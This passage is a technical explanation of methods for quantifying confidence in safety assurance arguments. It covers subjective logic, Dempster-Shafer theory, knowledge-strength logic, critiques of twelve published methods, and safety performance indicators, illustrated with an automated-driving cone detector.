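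The overall risk is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the stated risk. Almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the case is wrong, so making the calculation inside the case more precise would hardly change the result.

Bloomfield and Rushby think such estimates are mainly useful for comparing arguments, finding weak points and deciding how much assurance a less critical system needs. In the cone case, raising confidence in CC3 from 90% to 99% would increase the product from 76% to 83%. A larger test that raised the statistical figure from 93% to 99% would increase it only to 80%. This agrees with the earlier advice to look for images from different road works first. Under the product rule, the advice holds even if the figures for the other four claims are badly wrong, because an error in any of them changes both results by the same factor.

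## Keeping ignorance separate from disbelief

A confidence of 50% can describe two different situations. Suppose engineers lay 1,000 fallen cones on a test track and the detector finds 500. An assessor then has good grounds for estimating a 50% chance that it will find the next one, and the developers need a better detector. If nobody has tested the detector on fallen cones, an assessor might also write down 50% because no evidence favours either answer, but the developers then need to run a test.

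*Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2013) illustrates the same distinction with a coin toss and the question of whether a particular planet has life. A probability of 50% is well founded for the coin but may be only a guess for the planet. An analyst who has no way to write "I don't know" has to invent a value, which makes every result calculated from it unreliable.

### Belief, disbelief and uncommitted mass

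In Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, an assessor distributes one unit of "belief mass". For a claim that is true or false, the mass on "true" is belief and the mass on "false" is disbelief. Any mass the assessor cannot justify placing on either stays uncommitted. For the claim that it will find the next fallen cone, the well-tested detector gets 0.5 belief, 0.5 disbelief and no uncommitted mass, while all of the untested detector's mass is uncommitted.

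Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, illustrate the idea with an indicator light. An observer assigns 0.2 to "on", 0.5 to "off" and leaves 0.3 uncommitted. The belief that the light is on is 0.2. Its plausibility, which is the belief plus the uncommitted 0.3, is 0.5. The probability that the light is on therefore lies between 20% and 50%.

Diemert reports that Cyra and Górski were the first to apply the theory to assurance arguments. In their method, assessors mark a point on a grid, with one axis for the decision (from reject to accept) and the other for confidence in that decision. Some combinations, such as full acceptance with no confidence, are not allowed. Wang and colleagues later added separate measures for trustworthiness and appropriateness, the two properties of evidence that a confidence argument must establish. They also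 used experts' judgments of small arguments to calibrate the parameters, and tried the method on a railway safety case.

Guiochet and colleagues give simple formulas for passing confidence up an argument. Let g be the confidence in a claim, and let p and q be the strength of the links from claims B and C to claim A:

- B alone supports A: g(A) = p × g(B)
- B and C support A independently: g(A) = p × g(B) + q × g(C) − p × q × g(B) × g(C)

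With perfect links and confidence of 0.5 in B and 0.75 in C, the second formula gives 0.875. When A needs both claims, p and q become weights for the importance of B and C, and the highest possible confidence in A is the average of the two weights. If B is the only claim and has a weight of 1, complete confidence in B gives complete confidence in A. Oddly, adding a minor claim C with a weight of 0.2 lowers the result to 0.6, even if the assessor is completely sure of C.

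Guiochet and colleagues also assume that disbelief at the bottom of the argument is always zero. Their model can therefore represent missing evidence but not evidence against a claim, such as the 12 missed cones. Idmessaoud and colleagues, whose method Diemert treats as representative of this group, give each link two parameters, one for the effect of a true premise and one for that of a false premise. They also have a formula for premises that each support a conclusion a little but support it more strongly together.

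### When two sources contradict each other

Dempster's rule combines the belief masses of two sources. It multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to whatever the two have in common. Products of contradictory answers are discarded, and the rest are scaled up so that they add up to 1:

m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C whose overlap is A] / (1 − K)

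K is the total of the discarded products. In a 1984 book review, Lotfi Zadeh showed how the rule can fail when K is large. Two doctors examine a patient. One is 99% sure of meningitis, the other is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. K is therefore 0.9999, and the rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − K, which is also 0.0001. The result is 100% confidence in a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

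The result depends on both doctors leaving no mass uncommitted. If each moves one percentage point from the favoured diagnosis to "could be any of these", the rule gives 49% each to meningitis and concussion and only 1.5% to a tumour. Safety assessors should therefore never give a source an uncommitted mass of zero. They also need to look at K, because scaling hides conflict. Suppose one reviewer assigns 0.9 to "true", another assigns 0.9 to "false", and both leave 0.1 uncommitted. The combined result has 0.47 on each side and only 0.05 uncommitted, so the disagreement has halved the apparent ignorance.

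According to Herd and colleagues in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, Jøsang answers the criticism by saying that people have used the rule in situations it does not fit. He keeps it in subjective logic as one operator among many.

Idmessaoud and colleagues also developed a qualitative version of their approach using possibilistic logic, which suits qualitative assessment because it only compares degrees and never divides by a tiny remainder. It gives each claim two values. Possibility is the degree to which nothing known contradicts the claim, and necessity is the degree to which the available evidence supports it. Complete ignorance is a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0. If a conclusion needs several claims, its necessity is the lowest of theirs.

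If an assessor treats the earlier figures for the cone test (93%, 99%, 97%, 90%, 99% and 95%) as degrees of necessity, the result is 90%, compared with 76% by the product rule. An argument with 256 claims at 99% would still get 99%. Long arguments no longer lose all their confidence, but small doubts never add up, so a claim that rests on one slightly doubtful premise scores the same as one that rests on fifty. That seems too generous for a release decision. Possibilistic logic is better suited to finding the weakest claim.

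### Opinions in subjective logic

Subjective logic, which Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, developed partly from Dempster-Shafer theory, adds a starting probability and a direct link to statistics. An opinion about a claim has four parts: belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and a base rate a. The first three add up to 1. With r observations in favour of the claim and s against it, they are:

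- b = r / (r + s + W)
- d = s / (r + s + W)
- u = W / (r + s + W)

W is the weight of the starting assumption, normally 2. With no observations, u is 1, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates. A larger W makes u shrink more slowly.

The base rate is the probability that the assessor would give the claim without any evidence. It determines how to convert an opinion into a single expected probability:

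E = b + a × u

For an opinion with b = 0.2, d = 0.5, u = 0.3 and a = 0.6, the result is 0.38. Jøsang uses the example of a doctor who knows nothing about a new patient to explain why a base rate is needed. The default base rate of 0.5 would give the patient a 50% chance of having a rare disease. The share of infected people in the population is a much better base rate.

Every opinion with some uncertainty also corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve showing how likely each value of an unknown rate is. Its parameters are α = r + aW and β = s + (1 − a)W, and its mean, α / (α + β), equals E. With W = 2, a = 0.5 and no observations, the curve is flat, so every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. More observations make the curve narrower.

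For the cone detector, r is 2,334 and s is 106:

- b = 2,334 / 2,442 ≈ 0.956
- d = 106 / 2,442 ≈ 0.043
- u = 2 / 2,442 ≈ 0.001

Herd and Heinemann attach this opinion to their claim about the detector's performance, which needs care when the claim contains a threshold, as G2 does. The counts show how often the detector finds a cone, so the opinion is about the claim "the detector will find the next cone". The opinion would be the same if G2 required a recall of 99%, which the detector clearly does not reach. To assess G2, the assessor should find the share of the Beta distribution above 95%, which is the 93% calculated earlier. The disbelief of 0.043 is the detector's miss rate, not the chance that G2 is false.

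### Adding uncertainty for doubtful images

The uncertainty of 0.001 depends only on the number of cones. If all the test images came from sunny days, using ten times as many would reduce the uncertainty to 0.0001 but provide no evidence about rain. Herd and Heinemann therefore add uncertainty to the opinion to account for doubts about the dataset's quality.

One way to choose the amount is trust discounting, which *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) describes for judging what one person reports about another. The assessor forms a separate opinion about the source, with belief t, and then adjusts the original opinion:

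- new b = t × b
- new d = t × d
- new u = 1 − t + t × u

If an assessor's belief in CC3, the claim that the test images are representative, is 0.8, the cone opinion becomes 0.765 belief, 0.035 disbelief and 0.201 uncertainty. The expected probability of finding the next cone falls from 95.6% to 86.5%. Disbelief does not rise, even if the assessor has positive reasons to distrust the images, because flaws in the images are not evidence that the detector performs badly.

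By the formulas, an uncertainty of 0.201 corresponds to a test of about eight cones, so the discounting has a stronger effect than it appears to. If the developers later add road data to this opinion, a few dozen new cones will outweigh the original 2,440. That is sensible if the images were unrepresentative, but otherwise it wastes good evidence. Developers should keep the original counts and redo the discounting whenever their trust in the images changes.

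### Combining opinions

When a conclusion needs two claims, x and y, the assessor combines the opinions by conjunction:

- b = bₓb_y + [(1 − aₓ)a_y bₓu_y + aₓ(1 − a_y)uₓb_y] / (1 − aₓa_y)
- d = dₓ + d_y − dₓd_y
- u = uₓu_y + [(1 − a_y)bₓu_y + (1 − aₓ)uₓb_y] / (1 − aₓa_y)
- a = aₓa_y

When two sources, A and B, give opinions on the same claim, the assessor uses fusion instead. Cumulative fusion is equivalent to adding up the observations behind the two opinions. If both have the same base rate and some uncertainty, the formulas are:

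- b = (b_A u_B + b_B u_A) / (u_A + u_B − u_A u_B)
- d = (d_A u_B + d_B u_A) / (u_A + u_B − u_A u_B)
- u = u_A u_B / (u_A + u_B − u_A u_B)

Averaging fusion takes the mean of the observations and is meant for sources that share evidence. The table shows the results of applying all three operations to the opinions (0.80, 0.05, 0.15) and (0.60, 0.10, 0.30), both with a base rate of 0.5.

| Operation | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
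|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 0.590 | 0.145 | 0.265 |
| Cumulative fusion | 0.815 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Averaging fusion | 0.733 | 0.067 | 0.200 |

The expected probability after conjunction is 0.590 + 0.25 × 0.265, or 65.6%. This is exactly the product of the two original expectations, 87.5% and 75%. Subjective logic therefore requires independence, as the product rule does, and confidence still shrinks as an argument grows. Unlike the product rule, it also records how much of the shortfall comes from missing evidence. Jøsang notes that the spread of the resulting distribution is only approximate, and that the error is largest when both opinions are completely uncertain.

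Cumulative fusion requires evidence that does not overlap. If a developer computes two performance measures from the same 2,440 cones and fuses them as independent, the uncertainty falls by half even though the developer has examined no new images.

### Safety contracts with an untested backup

The 2024 study by Herd and colleagues combines opinions in a third way, by conditional deduction. The assessor needs an opinion about a premise, another about the conclusion if the premise is true, and a third about the conclusion if it is false. The expected probability follows from the ordinary rule:

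P(conclusion) = P(premise) × P(conclusion if true) + P(not premise) × P(conclusion if false)

In their construction-sign example, the premise is that the camera works within its specified conditions. No measurements are available for this premise, so they describe it as "very likely true with high confidence" and convert these words into the opinion (0.874, 0.051, 0.075), which gives an expected probability of 91.1%. The opinion for when the camera works comes from test data. The function found 500 of 510 signs, which gives an expected probability of 97.9%. The opinion for when the camera has a fault is complete uncertainty, because nobody has yet shown that the function would notice the fault and switch off.

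Deduction gives the top claim a belief of 0.89, a disbelief of 0.018 and an uncertainty of 0.092. Herd and colleagues report an expected probability of 98%, but with the usual base rate of 0.5 for the untested claim, their inputs give 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5, or about 94%. The 98% fits a base rate of about 0.98 for the top claim, which counts nearly all the remaining uncertainty as belief. A manager who saw only the 98% would think that the missing evidence about camera faults hardly mattered. If the developers tested the shutdown and it worked 99 times out of 100, the calculated probability would rise from 94% to 98% because of evidence rather than an assumed base rate.

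### Defeaters as challengers

*Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) extends the calculation to arguments with open defeaters. A defeater gets its own opinion and "challenges" the opinion it attacks, using one of two operators, the refuting challenger or the sceptical challenger. According to Herd and Heinemann, the refuting challenger can move belief in the claim to disbelief while leaving uncertainty unchanged. This suits a rebutting defeater, but a doubt about the grounds for a claim should increase uncertainty instead.

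Simple formulas can illustrate the two effects, though the published operators may differ in detail. If c is the belief in the defeater:

- Refuting: new b = b(1 − c), new d = d + bc, new u = u
- Sceptical: new b = b(1 − c), new d = d(1 − c), new u = u + c(b + d)

The effect of a defeater with belief 0.2 on the cone opinion depends on the type of defeater. If the defeater is that the detector misses most fallen cones, the refuting formula gives (0.765, 0.235, 0.001) for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If it is that the testers ran an older version of the network, the sceptical formula gives (0.765, 0.035, 0.201). Belief is the same in both cases, but the higher disbelief in the first is a reason to improve the detector, while the higher uncertainty in the second is a reason to run a new test.

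Diemert and Weber set out 12 rules for how any numerical method should treat defeaters, and let users of Certus write their own formulas. Certus checks whether the users' conditional formulas comply with the rules before it calculates anything.

Another option is to derive an opinion from the number of defeaters the developers have eliminated. A tool described in fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* does this, using a method by Duan and colleagues. In its example, the developers have eliminated 15 of 29 defeaters for the top goal. The result has the same weakness as a Baconian score, because it depends on how finely the team divides its doubts.

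### A calculation for a whole GSN diagram

The methods so far cover single steps. In their May 2026 proposal for a compositional semantics, Herd and colleagues set out rules for turning an entire GSN diagram into a calculation:

| Part of the diagram | How to calculate with it |
|---|---|
| Goal, evidence or assumption | Give it an opinion |
| Link from a premise to a conclusion | Conditional deduction |
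| Strategy in which every claim is necessary | Conjunction, then deduction |
| Strategy in which any one claim is enough | Disjunction, then deduction |
| Strategy with several arguments for the same claim | Fusion, then deduction |
| Assumption attached to a goal | Keep the result conditional on it, or include it once by deduction |

The last rule prevents double counting. Once the calculation includes doubt about an assumption at one goal, it must not include that doubt again at any goal above it.

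In Herd and colleagues' example, the top goal needs two claims. Two separate arguments support the first claim, but one of them has no evidence yet. Either of two safety measures would be enough for the second claim. The three items of evidence have the opinions (0.9, 0, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). For every link, they assume a belief of 0.95 in the conclusion if the premise is true and complete disbelief if the premise is false.

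The top goal is rated (0.74, 0.05, 0.21). With no evidence it would be (0, 0, 1), so ignorance at the bottom of the argument is still visible at the top. With perfect evidence it would be (0.86, 0, 0.14). Belief cannot go higher because the evidence passes through three levels of links, each at 0.95. To get beyond 0.86, the developers would have to justify the links better, for example with the confidence arguments attached to assurance claim points.

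The assumption of complete disbelief when a premise is false is harder to accept. Herd and colleagues call it conservative. Under this assumption, the third item of evidence gives the opinion (0.57, 0.30, 0.13) on the claim it supports, so all the disbelief in the evidence becomes disbelief in the claim. This is reasonable if the disbelief means that a safety measure probably failed its test. But if it means that the test report is unsound, the calculation is an instance of the fallacy of denying the antecedent. For the link from Sn1 to G2, the assessor should assume complete uncertainty when the report is unsound, so that the 0.30 counts as uncertainty.

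### What an assessor must still judge

Even this small example contains seven deductions, each with two conditional opinions. Herd and colleagues gave every positive opinion one value and every negative opinion another. In a real safety case, someone would have to justify each value. Observations can supply some, such as how often a shutdown worked after a camera fault. For the rest, experts have to translate words into numbers. Cyra and Górski surveyed people about a verbal scale of this kind and found that the steps between levels were uneven, so spacing the levels evenly would misrepresent what people mean.

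The assessor must also decide whether a step needs conjunction or fusion, whether the evidence overlaps, and how much uncertainty to add for poor data. The current semantics has no systematic way to handle overlapping evidence. Herd and colleagues regard developing one as an important next step, since several measures often rely on the same dataset or model.

The base rate has a large effect on the expected probability only when evidence is scarce. For the discounted cone opinion (0.765, 0.035, 0.201), a base rate of 0.1 gives an expected probability of 78.5%, and a base rate of 0.9 gives 94.6%. An assessor who reports only the expected probability is again mixing ignorance with disbelief. For safety decisions, it is better to set a minimum for belief and a maximum for disbelief, because neither limit depends on the base rate.

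### Knowledge strength as a simpler alternative

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, avoid numbers altogether. They object that a number does not reveal how somebody arrived at it. In their method, a claim is true or false only if there is strong knowledge to support that verdict, and otherwise it is uncertain. Strong knowledge has to meet four criteria:

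- Direction: The evidence consistently favours one answer, there is enough of it, and the assessors have looked for counter-evidence.
- Interpretation: The meaning of the evidence is not in dispute.
- Source: The source is trustworthy and has no conflict of interest, or another trusted party has verified the evidence.
- Method: The people who produced the evidence used a recognised method correctly, or independent experts have approved a new one.

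To pass the result upwards, the assessor first checks the justification for the argument step. If the justification is true, the conclusion takes the value of the claims below it. If the justification is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain.

The example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in images. The developers want to claim that it detects cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. The tool matched experts on a set of test images, and the knowledge behind that result is strong. But nobody knows whether experts find more cracks on site than in images, so the top claim is uncertain, however good the test results are.

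The result is the same for the cone detector. Even if Sn1 is flawless, G2 is uncertain as long as CC3 is. If the images turned out to be unrepresentative, G2 would still be uncertain rather than false, which avoids the fallacy in the numerical example.

Jøsang objects that, in three-valued logic of this kind, a conclusion that needs a hundred independent claims counts as uncertain when nothing is known about any of them. Such a conclusion is almost certainly false, just as a hundred coin tosses will almost certainly not all be heads. This makes little difference to a release decision, because Hafver and colleagues would not accept an argument with any uncertainty left.

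A bigger drawback is that the method cannot rank doubts. A slight concern about the labels and a serious one about the images both make the top claim uncertain. Hafver and colleagues show how to turn their rule into a probability for this purpose, but advise against it because the result would look too precise. They have not yet tested the method on real cases.

When developers know little about a claim, they may still treat it as an assumption if they can enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond. For example, nobody knows how well the cone detector works in heavy rain, but the developers would not need to know if a reliable rain sensor switched the function off.

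## Checking whether a confidence method can be trusted

Given the same six figures for the cone test, the product rule returns 76% and possibilistic logic returns 90%. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, so a manager deciding whether to release needs a reason to trust one method over another. The people who propose these methods have seldom given one.

### Twelve methods, recalculated and varied

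*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examines twelve methods from fifteen papers. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or a related approach such as subjective logic, and one uses a weighted average. A less detailed version appeared in *Safety Science* in 2017.

Most of the papers supported their method with a single worked example that gave a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway first recalculated each example, then changed it in a way that should have had an obvious effect on confidence. They kept the original weights and combination rules where they could, so that nobody could blame a strange result on misuse of the method.

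Graydon and Holloway had difficulty recalculating some of the published examples. Denney, Pai and Habli had not published all their inputs, so Graydon and Holloway found the missing ones by trial and error. Cyra and Górski's conversion functions were available only inside their software, which they agreed to share. Duan and colleagues confirmed an error in their published figures. Two papers had no example that could be recalculated, and the example in a third was too unclear to vary. For each of the other nine methods, Graydon and Holloway found at least one variation of the example that gave an implausible result.

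### Bad news that hardly changes the result

One variation concerns a method by Ayoub and colleagues. The argument covers 21 hazards, and formal proofs support the claims about 20 of them. Belief in the top claim, that the developers have dealt with every hazard, is 0.801. Suppose somebody entered the wrong premises into the proof software for one hazard, so that belief in the claim about that hazard falls from 0.80 to 0.05. Belief in the top claim falls only to 0.765. In another variation, operating records show that a potentially catastrophic hazard occurs far more often than the limit allows, and belief in the top claim is still 0.777. The method averages the 21 beliefs with equal weights, so no single claim can change the result by more than about 0.05.

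Graydon and Holloway also merged 19 of the hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that belief then falls from 0.765 to 0.079 and that the method would reject the argument. But they seem to have divided by 21 when only three claims were left. Dividing by three gives a belief of 0.555 and an uncertainty of 0.075 instead of 0.868, so the method would probably still accept the argument. Belief still drops by 0.21 just because the hazards were relabelled, which is a serious fault in the method.

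The method of Duan and colleagues gives a similar result for an airport X-ray machine. The top claim, that the developers have eliminated all causes of excessive radiation, rests on one claim about the software and another about a timer interlock. Suppose a proof supports the software claim with a belief of 0.95, but a test fails and provides a disbelief of 0.95. Belief and disbelief in the software claim are then 0.49 each, and belief in the top claim is 0.90, compared with 0.94 in the original example. If the developers add a weak code inspection that finds nothing wrong, belief in the software claim rises to 0.51 and exceeds disbelief, despite the failed test. Graydon and Holloway object that engineers should find out why the test failed.

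A second cause of the 0.90, which they do not discuss, is that the calculation joins the two claims with "or", as if either working software or a working interlock were enough by itself. If the top claim needs both, multiplying the beliefs (0.49 × 0.81) gives about 0.40.

In a third example, by Zhao and colleagues, confidence that a system is safe depends partly on whether the list of hazards is complete. With 85% confidence in the list, confidence in safety is 89.5%. Raising confidence in the list to 99.9% raises confidence in safety to 90.0%. An assessor with 0.1% confidence in the list, who is almost certain that hazards are missing, would still be 86.4% confident that the system is safe.

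Cyra and Górski's method has the opposite fault. Graydon and Holloway imagined a system with 20 hazards. The assessor is certain that the developers have dealt with four, has very high confidence about 13 and high confidence about three. Because the method multiplies beliefs, the result is very low confidence in the system. The result is the same if the assessor is certain about 19 hazards and the claim about the twentieth has almost no support, so a manager who sees only "very low" cannot tell whether the cause is many small doubts or one large gap.

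### What the counterexamples establish

Graydon and Holloway warn against basing release decisions on these confidence methods because the proposers bear the burden of showing that their methods give trustworthy results. They do not say that probability theory or Dempster-Shafer theory is wrong.

They found only two attempts to provide such evidence. Cyra and Górski had 31 master's students rate small arguments and compared the ratings with their method's output. The typical difference was between 0.66 and 1.10 steps on a verbal scale, about as large as the difference between two ratings by the same student. This is encouraging, but Cyra and Górski had used the same ratings to set up the method. Nair and colleagues presented their method to 21 safety experts. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments of evidence more accurate, and eight were neutral. The experts had no data on the method's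 accuracy, so their agreement is weak evidence.

A counterexample proves that a method can fail, but not how often it does. Graydon and Holloway accept that a method might be accurate in most cases, and ask for controlled experiments or historical studies to show it. They did not test qualitative methods in the same way. They are stricter with quantitative methods because readers may trust a precise figure more than a verbal judgement, even when equally little is known about both.

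### Replies from the authors of newer methods

Bloomfield and Rushby answer the study point by point. They accept the criticism of multiplication, which is one reason they no longer recommend the product rule for general use. They attribute most of the other counterexamples to calculating confidence in arguments before checking that they are sound. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers would reject the claim with the faulty proof, and nobody would calculate confidence in it until the developers had fixed the proof. For the incomplete hazard list, they would multiply the 90% confidence in the other claims by the confidence in the list. This gives 76.5% for a list at 85% and 89.9% for a list at 99.9%, which is much more sensible.

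The reply about soundness works when a claim is plainly unsupported, but it is weaker when a doubtful claim passes review. Suppose a top claim needs 20 lower claims, 19 with 99% confidence and one with 80%. An equal-weight average is 98%, which hides the weak claim. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their new rules are also not very sensitive to one weak claim among many. They suggest keeping the product rule as an extra check. Here it would give 66%, low enough that someone would look for the cause.

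Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss a case with two claims, one with 95% confidence and one with 50%, whose equal-weight average is 72.5%. If an author divides the first claim into ten claims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because each part of a divided test campaign would contain less evidence and deserve less confidence. That is true of test campaigns but not necessarily of hazards, where one proof may cover all ten parts. A better answer is to use their own weighted formula. If the first claim covers half of the risk, each of its ten parts should get a weight of 5%, and the result stays at 72.5%.

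Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, trace the implausible results to three causes. The older methods do not define what it means for a claim to be true or to follow from others. Their combination rules have built-in weaknesses. They also accept badly formed safety cases, so contradictions in the text pass into the calculation. Bayesian networks, for instance, need the probability that the conclusion is true when a premise is false, which experts can rarely estimate. If experts set it too high, a crucial premise can be false with little effect on the result.

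Nešić and colleagues therefore calculate only a lower limit, which gives no credit for cases where a premise is false. Users no longer have to estimate the effect of false premises, though they still have to supply the other probabilities. Nešić and colleagues applied their method to the modified examples from the 2016 study and report that it behaves as expected. This is progress, but a method designed with known counterexamples in mind should pass them, and a case its designers have not seen would be a harder test.

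### What practitioners use

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) invited 29 people who had worked on real assurance cases and interviewed 19 of them for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, which appeared in a journal in 2025. All 19 used review by colleagues or other experts, 12 used defeaters and nine used checklists.

Those who objected to numerical methods doubted that anyone could reduce a nuanced assessment to a number, or that the results were trustworthy. The practitioners described barriers that apply to confidence methods more widely: extra work, too little guidance, subjective judgements, and results that are hard to interpret.

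It is easy to check how much work a method requires. According to Graydon and Holloway, the method of Zhao and colleagues needs nine probabilities and a table for every reasoning step, so an argument with 100 steps needs 900 probabilities and 100 tables. Nair and colleagues' method adds at least 51 diagram elements for every item of evidence.

The 19 practitioners were a convenience sample, chosen because the researchers could easily reach them. Even in a random sample, 12 out of 19 would be compatible with anywhere from about 38% to 84% of all practitioners using defeaters. This sample may also overstate the use of defeaters, because Diemert and Weber develop methods based on them, and people who know their work may be more likely both to use defeaters and to accept an invitation. The unanimous answer about review is less likely to mislead, but practitioners may prefer review because it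 is familiar, and its popularity is not evidence that reviewers reach the right verdict.

### Challenger and the case for graded numbers

The usual warning against precise figures is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Managers had trusted numerical estimates over engineers' doubts about the seals. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100.

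Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle mission. If the risk of loss were 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights would be 0.025%. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would be 22%. Their estimate was also numerical, and it was far better. Assessors of a safety case must not treat a figure as settling a concern that someone has raised in words. If an engineer doubts the seals in cold weather, the assessor should ask which input represents that doubt, because the result doesn't address it if no input does.

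The best argument for expressing confidence as a number comes from systems whose parts carry different risks. Rushby (2017) uses the example of the aircraft software guideline DO-178C, which sets 71 objectives for the most critical level and 69, 62 and 26 for the levels below. The number that require independent checking falls from 33 to 21, 8 and 5. If meeting all 71 objectives makes a compelling case, meeting 26 must make a weaker one, and Rushby wants to measure how much weaker.

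Counting objectives cannot provide this, because the first step down removes only two objectives but a third of the independent checks. A rough confidence estimate could at least show whether the lost checks matter more than the lost objectives. Errors also matter less in this comparison than in a release decision, because an assessor who is too optimistic about both levels in the same way may still compare them correctly.

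### Testing a method on one's own case

Graydon and Holloway propose studying whether different people get similar results, whether different but equally acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether low confidence predicts accidents. A team can try small versions of these studies on its own safety case, along with the variations that exposed flaws in the twelve methods. The team should first write down how it expects each change to affect the result and what result would be high enough for the decision, since few of the twelve methods specify such a threshold. Otherwise it is too easy to find an explanation for any result.

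1. Vary the inputs. Change one estimate at a time within the range that experts consider reasonable, and see whether the decision changes.
2. Insert known counter-evidence. Make a claim false that the argument cannot do without.
3. Split one claim into two that together mean the same thing. The result should hardly change.
4. Compare independent assessors. Have two people rate the same argument separately and, if there is time, have two teams write separate arguments.
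5. Compare past estimates with outcomes.

The first three tests take an afternoon. The table shows their results for three simple ways of combining the six figures for the cone test: 93% for the statistics, then 99%, 97%, 90%, 99% and 95% for CC1 to CC5.

| Change to the cone case | Product rule | Equal-weight average | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 96% | 90% |
| CC3 (representative images) lowered from 90% to 50% | 42% | 89% | 50% |
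| CC1 (same configuration) lowered to 5%, because build records show another version of the network | 4% | 80% | 5% |
| CC3 split into day and night images, each rated 95% | 76% | 96% | 93% |
| CC3 split into day and night images, each rated 90% | 68% | 95% | 90% |

The average fails the second test because a result of 80% can't be justified when the report is about another version of the network. The product rule and the lowest value both give much lower results in this case.

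Splitting CC3 causes smaller problems. If the two parts are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, both are true about 90% of the time, the same as the original claim. The product rule correctly stays at 76%. The lowest value rises to 93%, because the doubt about the images is now divided between two claims and this method uses only the lowest-rated claim. An assessor who gives each part the same 90% as the original claim has in effect become more doubtful, and the product falls to 68%. The team can find out whether real assessors adjust their ratings after a split only by asking some of them to rate both versions.

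For the fourth test, if a second assessor rates each of the six claims two percentage points lower, the product falls from 76% to 67%. If the team had set its limit at 70%, the two assessors would reach opposite decisions although they hardly disagree about any claim. Assessors should also rate the same argument again after a few weeks, since Cyra and Górski's students often differed from their own earlier ratings by most of a step. Agreement is necessary but does not make a method accurate, since, as Graydon and Holloway point out, a method that always gives the result "medium" is perfectly repeatable.

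The last test is the most informative and takes the longest. Accidents are rare and safety cases are usually confidential, so a team will learn little by waiting for top claims to fail. It can instead record lower-level claims that somebody later checks, such as "the labels are correct" or "the test used the current version". Suppose an assessor gave 90% confidence to each of 20 such claims, and five turned out to be false. If the 90% figure were right and the claims were independent, five or more would be false only about 4% of the time, so the assessor is probably overconfident.

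Twenty claims are far too few to check higher ratings. If all 20 were rated at 99% and none proved false, the actual success rate could easily be 95%, because at that rate all 20 would still hold 36% of the time. Teams that report 99% or more for a single claim usually have no record that could support it.

A method that fails the second test should have no part in a release decision. It may still help in choosing what to work on next, provided it ranks the doubts in the same order when the inputs vary.

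### Choosing a method

None of these methods has an established record of predicting which systems turn out to be safe, so the choice depends mostly on what the team has to decide and what it already knows. Most teams should start with the method in the first row of the table and add a calculation only if it could change a decision. The costs in the table are rough comparisons and exclude the cost of collecting the evidence.

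| Decision | Method | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the argument sound enough to rely on at all? | Structured review with defeaters | The written argument, its evidence and independent reviewers | Moderate, mostly reviewers' time |
| Is this report good enough for this claim? | Confidence argument at an assurance claim point | Test plans, build records and checks of the data | Low for one link, high for every link |
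| Which doubt should the team work on first? | Product rule or sum of doubts | One rough probability for each claim | Low |
| How much assurance does a less critical part need? | Bloomfield and Rushby's rules for each kind of argument | Probabilities, shares of the risk and a reason for each choice of rule | Moderate |
| Could one hidden cause undermine several claims? | Bayesian network for that part of the argument | A probability for every combination of causes | High, and it needs a specialist |
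| Should the team improve the system or test it more? | Subjective logic | Test counts or expert ratings, and two conditional opinions for each link | Moderate for one step, high for a whole case |
| May a system with a clean record run for longer? | Conservative Bayesian inference | Failure-free operation and justified confidence that there are no serious faults | Low to calculate, high to justify |
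| Is anything still too uncertain for release? | Three-valued logic based on knowledge strength | A judgement of direction, interpretation, source and method for each claim | Moderate |

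## Updating confidence while the system operates

The estimates so far describe a system on the day of release. They can become outdated as cars drive through road works that weren't in the images collected before release, mechanics replace cameras, and developers update the software. In a dynamic safety case, which Denney, Pai and Habli proposed in 2015, engineers link the claims to data from operation so that confidence can rise or fall as the data arrive. Later work deals with which data to collect and how to calculate confidence from them.

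### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to make this link with safety performance indicators (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI by a metric, a threshold and a claim. The metric must be measured, for example as incidents per million kilometres. Meeting the threshold supports the claim, while failing to meet it, called an SPI violation, means that the claim is false. UL 4600 uses the same definition, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024).

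The number of cones one camera misses becomes a safety performance indicator (SPI) only after someone works out how many misses are acceptable, given the car's other sensors. Smooth cornering, which passengers like, isn't an SPI unless a safety claim depends on it.

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators, such as missed detections on a single sensor, can give a warning before anyone gets hurt. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. It also strongly recommends comparing the two kinds to check whether the leading indicators predict harm.

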